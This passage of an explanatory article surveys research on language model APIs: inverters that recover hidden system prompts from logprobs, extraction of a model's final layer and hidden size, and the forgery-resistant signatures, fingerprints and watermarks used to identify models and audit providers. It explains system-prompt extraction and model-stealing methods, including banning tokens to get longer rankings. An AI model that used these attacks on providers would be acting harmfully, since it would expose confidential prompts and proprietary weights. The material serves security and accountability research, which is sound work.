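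The inverter was much worse at recovering system messages. On a measure of how many tokens its guess shares with the real prompt, it scored 89 out of 100 for familiar prompts to Llama 2 Chat, but only 38 and 34 for two collections of system messages. Extra training on 50 examples from each collection raised these scores to 51 and 44. On a different model, Mistral, an inverter trained on Llama 2 did worse than a method that reads only the text of the answers. All of the inverter's targets were open models, so the paper does not show that the attack works on a commercial API.

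The attack by Nazir and colleagues still weakens part of the case for treating the leak as a feature. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues had set prompt recovery aside as a known threat that their method only made cheaper. A year later, cheaper logprobs had more than doubled the rate of exact recovery for Llama 2 Chat. Nazir and colleagues wrote that providers should not rely on the cost of queries to protect sensitive prompts, and that removing the logit bias would block their attack.

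### How much do providers still show?

Erdil had predicted that labs would remove the features behind the 2024 attack, even if this made their APIs less useful. Most commercial providers have since done so, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They now return only the logprob of the token the model produced and no longer offer a logit bias, so the 2024 methods do not work on these APIs.

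A rough estimate of the hidden size is still possible with a very large number of samples. Ellis and colleagues tested this on 32 open models. Their estimates were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models. For models with billions of parameters, they needed more than 200 billion tokens. An average error of 23% is too large to settle a question like the one about gpt-3.5-turbo, since 4,608 is only 12.5% more than 4,096.

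OpenAI has gone further with some of its recent models. Its *Changelog* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, as not supporting logprobs. The November entry for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, does not mention them. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, customers must leave logprobs out of their requests unless they switch off the model's reasoning. They can do this with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

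*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, still returned logprobs when tested. OpenRouter offers both open and closed models, so the share for closed models may differ. The paper also presents a way to monitor a model by comparing the logprobs it returns over time, which can detect a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning. A provider could therefore let customers check for unannounced updates without giving them the full outputs that expose the image.

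## Can a model be identified by its outputs, and what does he want that for?

A model's image, the d-dimensional space that contains all its outputs, identifies the model but is easy to imitate. Anyone who has collected enough outputs to find the image can combine them into new ones that also lie in it. For the toy model from the first section, two genuine outputs are enough:

(3, −1, −2, 0) = 1.25 × (2, −0.4, −1.6, 0) + 0.25 × (2, −2, 0, 0).

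D's entry is 0 and the other three add up to 0, so an auditor who checks only the image would accept this fake. In his two latest papers on signatures, Finlayson looks for a signature that is harder to imitate.

### From a plane to an ellipse

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses a second constraint on a model's outputs, which Carlini and colleagues had described in an appendix to their 2024 paper as a way to steal more of the final layer. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) selected the 2025 paper for an oral presentation in 2026.

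Nearly all current language models normalize the hidden state by rescaling its d numbers so that the vector always has the same length. The toy model's hidden state (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. If all the toy model's hidden states have length 1, they lie on a circle. Multiplying by W stretches the circle into an ellipse inside the plane of possible outputs. In a real model, the hidden states lie on a sphere with thousands of dimensions, and W stretches it into an ellipsoid with the same number of dimensions.

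An auditor who knows the final layer can test an output by calculating the hidden state it requires and measuring that state's length. The fake output (3, −1, −2, 0) requires the hidden state (1, 1), which has length 1.41. This output lies in the right plane but off the ellipse. The auditor needs only one output and doesn't need the prompt or the rest of the model.

Finlayson and his coauthors tried the test on four open models: Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. They first moved each model's outputs into the images of the others, as a forger would, so that they could be told apart only by the ellipse. The model that produced an output was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude. The test even separated the final Olmo 2 from the last version saved before it.

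### What a forger would have to pay

The obvious way to fake such outputs is to find the ellipse first. Finding the image takes about d outputs, but finding the ellipse takes d(d + 3)/2, which is five for the toy model and 8.4 million for a hidden size of 4,096. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost of collecting the outputs at OpenAI's September 2025 prices.

| Model | Hidden size | Outputs needed | Estimated cost |
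|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (upper limit) | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| A 70-billion-parameter model, at gpt-4-turbo's price | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

The cost grows slightly faster than the cube of the hidden size. If gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden size is really 4,096, extracting its ellipse would cost about a third less.

A rich competitor could afford even the last row, but would then have to fit an ellipse to the outputs. With the usual methods, the time this takes grows with d⁶, so doubling the hidden size d multiplies it by 64. Finlayson and colleagues timed the fit in up to 256 dimensions on 64 processors. They extrapolated that it would take thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model, but warned against taking the figure literally. They accurately recovered the ellipse of a model with one million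 parameters and a hidden size of 64, so a small model's signature offers little protection.

Some faster fitting methods depend on how quickly computers can multiply large matrices, and the paper called the theoretical limit an open question. In November 2026 OpenAI released a proof, with a version for the proof checker Lean, that the matrix multiplication exponent is exactly 9/4 (Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). That would reduce the fit to about d^4.5 steps in theory, but it would not speed up practical computing.

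With either exponent, the work required grows polynomially, far more slowly than the work of breaking good encryption. Finlayson and colleagues also could not rule out a shortcut that produces new points without finding the whole ellipse, so they called the signature "forgery-resistant" rather than "unforgeable".

### Signatures from the order of tokens

The ellipse test needs the logprobs of at least d tokens, far more than commercial APIs normally return. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, published in June 2026, Finlayson and colleagues used only the order of the tokens, from most to least likely.

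Four tokens can be ranked in 24 orders, but the toy model can produce only 12 of them. Its logits for A, B and C add up to zero and D's is always 0, so at least one of the three ranks above D and at least one below, which means D is always second or third. If D comes first or last, the output is from another model.

The share of possible orders that a model can produce shrinks quickly as models grow. A model with seven tokens and a hidden size of 3 can typically produce 352 of 5,040 orders, or 7%. One with 32,000 tokens and a hidden size of 400 can produce about 10^2,608 out of 10^130,271. Two unrelated models are therefore extremely unlikely to share even one complete order.

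An auditor does not need the complete order of tokens, but does need more than the first few, because nearly any token can come first in a large model. To check a list of the top k tokens against a set of weights, a program searches for a hidden state that puts those k tokens in the right order and all other tokens below them. If none exists, the list did not come from those weights.

The team took 100 complete orders from a late version of Pythia 70M, which has a hidden size of 512 and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, and checked them against other models. None of the orders fit any other model, or even the same model after one more training step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001. Much shorter lists ruled out less similar models, and fewer than 100 tokens were enough to rule out random weights.

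They also checked one order from Olmo 3, with 8 billion parameters, against the version AI2 had trained further to follow instructions. The order stopped fitting at 2,481 tokens, and finding that point took about half an hour. A single order is weak evidence, but it shows that the check is feasible for a model of this size.

One use is checking whether a leak is real. Suppose someone publishes what they say are the weights of a closed model whose API reveals token orders. If the orders do not fit the weights, the leak is fake. If they do, whoever published the weights almost certainly had the real final layer.

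Token orders can also leak information about the model. Finlayson and colleagues used each token's position in the order as a rough substitute for its logit and applied the singular-value method from 2024. With enough complete orders, they recovered Pythia's hidden size and an approximate version of W. The approximation was too coarse to imitate the signature, but the recovery shows that hiding the probabilities is not enough to protect the final layer.

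The provider can reduce this leak by shortening the list. For Pythia 70M, the workable list length, k, ranged from roughly 370 to 16,000 tokens. At 370 tokens, half of the 100 lists were already enough to rule out a sibling model trained on slightly different data. Below 16,000, the stolen version of W was less accurate than using the sibling's W in its place. Finlayson and colleagues suggested setting k equal to the hidden size as a cautious choice.

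That would still mean 512 tokens for Pythia 70M and 4,096 for Olmo 3, whereas OpenAI's API returned five in early 2024. If customers can ban tokens, they can get a longer list without the provider's help. They ban the top token, repeat the query to see which one comes next, and continue down the list, using one query per token.

### How unforgeable is "unforgeable"?

The claim rests on a proof that uses models with a hidden size of 2. As the toy model's hidden state makes half a turn around its circle, the tokens pass through these orders:

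ADCB → ADBC → ABDC → BADC → BDAC → BDCA → BCDA

Two neighboring tokens swap at every step. Each pair swaps exactly once, so the last order is the reverse of the first. Some sequences obey these rules but no matrix can produce them; the smallest have five tokens. Mathematicians had already shown that deciding whether a matrix exists for a given sequence is at least as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A fast method for finding a matrix that fits any given set of orders would also settle this question, so no such method exists unless P = NP, meaning that every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, but nobody has disproved it.

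This result is stronger than the one for the ellipse, but it concerns the worst case. It rules out a method that is fast for every set of orders, while a forger needs only one that works on a particular trained model. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledged that the average difficulty of such problems is unknown and that their result is not a cryptographic guarantee.

They tried an attack themselves, on a random matrix with 128 tokens and a hidden size of 64. They trained a second matrix to reproduce the first one's orders, but this generally failed when they used more than 50. With 48 orders, three of five attempts succeeded, but the copies fit none of 2,000 further orders from the original. They tested only one method of attack, on a matrix far smaller than a real model's.

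The proof also covers only one kind of forgery, in which someone constructs fake weights that allow the same orders as the real ones. Someone who wants to blame a model for an output it never gave needs just one convincing fake order. It is still an open question whether making one is hard, for both rankings and ellipses.

One such fake is trivial to make by reversing a real output. If the toy model can produce ADBC, it can also produce CBDA, because flipping the sign of the hidden state reverses the order. The same method works on any ellipse centered on zero. A reversed order is not much use to a forger, since it puts the least likely tokens first, and a short top-k list does not contain enough information to construct it.

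### Compared with fingerprints and watermarks

The signatures are easy to erase. Any change to the final layer produces a different signature, and a small change to the logprobs also changes the ellipse signature. This helps customers detect updates, but it also lets someone who steals a model remove its signature with a little training.

Developers who want to recognize a stolen model can train a fingerprint into it, typically an unusual response to a particular prompt. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2026) describes a fingerprint designed to survive fine-tuning and deliberate attempts to remove it. The method cryptographically ties the prompts to their responses, so that nobody can pass off a chance response as proof of ownership. But the developer has to add the fingerprint in advance, and the person checking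 has to be able to query the model.

Watermarks also need the provider's cooperation. The provider makes the model favor certain tokens according to a rule, and a statistical test can later detect the pattern. The test needs only the text, but the text has to be long enough. A signature is present without anyone adding it and can be detected from a single output, but that output has to include far more than the text.

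An outsider can often identify a model from its text alone. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked 94 models to answer everyday questions such as "Name a sound" with one word, and recorded how often each model gave each answer. Forty answers from an unidentified model were then enough to identify it 92.5% of the time.

Parikh then spent $7.20 checking 96 OpenRouter endpoints that offered open models, and 92 matched the model they advertised. One endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick produced outputs like those of Google's Gemma 4. Its outputs also identified the model as Gemma 4, and the token counts on its bills matched the way Gemma splits text. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release, but did not explain the token counts.

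This method works on today's APIs, which matters more to an auditor than a hardness proof. But it has limits that signatures do not share. It can only choose among models it has already profiled, and a hidden system prompt lowered its accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. For one endpoint, it could not distinguish Kimi K2.5 with reasoning switched off from the older Kimi K2. A dishonest provider could also recognize the published questions and send them to the genuine model.

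### Holding providers to account

In the ellipse paper, Finlayson and colleagues connected signatures to regulation and to accountability for choices providers make out of public view. They gave the example of a user who receives a harmful output and sues the provider, which denies that its model produced the output. If the law required providers to deposit their ellipses with a trusted third party, that party could check the disputed output without the provider having to hand over the rest of the model or its hidden prompts.

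The idea comes from message authentication in cryptography, where a sender and a recipient share a secret key. The sender uses the key to compute a tag for each message, and the recipient uses it to check the tag. Here the ellipse is the key, the probabilities are the message, and their exact position on the ellipse serves as the tag. As with any shared key, anyone who can check an output can also fake one, so both sides in a dispute would have to trust the third party.

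The scheme has another weakness, because each token's logprobs carry the signature separately. Someone could save many genuine outputs and arrange them so that their top tokens form a message the model never wrote. Finlayson and colleagues proposed two defenses. The provider could keep a record of everything its model has produced, which may be too expensive, or the third party could use an inverter, like the one Finlayson built with Nazir, to check whether each output fits the text before it. That inverter usually got the exact prompt wrong when given only a single step, though a rough guess might be enough to detect a crude rearrangement.

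Both defenses assume that the user has the logprobs, but most people keep only the text of a conversation. A provider that expects lawsuits could also stop returning logprobs or slightly alter them. A law that only required providers to deposit the ellipse would therefore achieve little.

Finlayson discussed accountability more broadly in a lecture at USC on 8 April 2026. He opened with Reflection 70B, which its developer announced in September 2024 as the world's best open-source model. Three days later, a user reported that the model's API was passing requests to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and deleting the word "claude" from the answers. His reasons for studying forensics included copyright, privacy and responsibility for harmful outputs. He also warned the class that similar behavior does not prove copying, since models with similar training data and designs can behave alike.

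In the second half of the lecture, the students acted as a legislature drafting a law on AI transparency. Finlayson gave them ten proposals to debate, including mandatory disclosure of logprobs, the deposit of model weights with a neutral party, and legal protection for researchers who probe APIs. He does not endorse any of them in his slides. He also asked whether capable open models could be dangerous and whether there is a legitimate safety argument for keeping weights private, and left both questions to the class.
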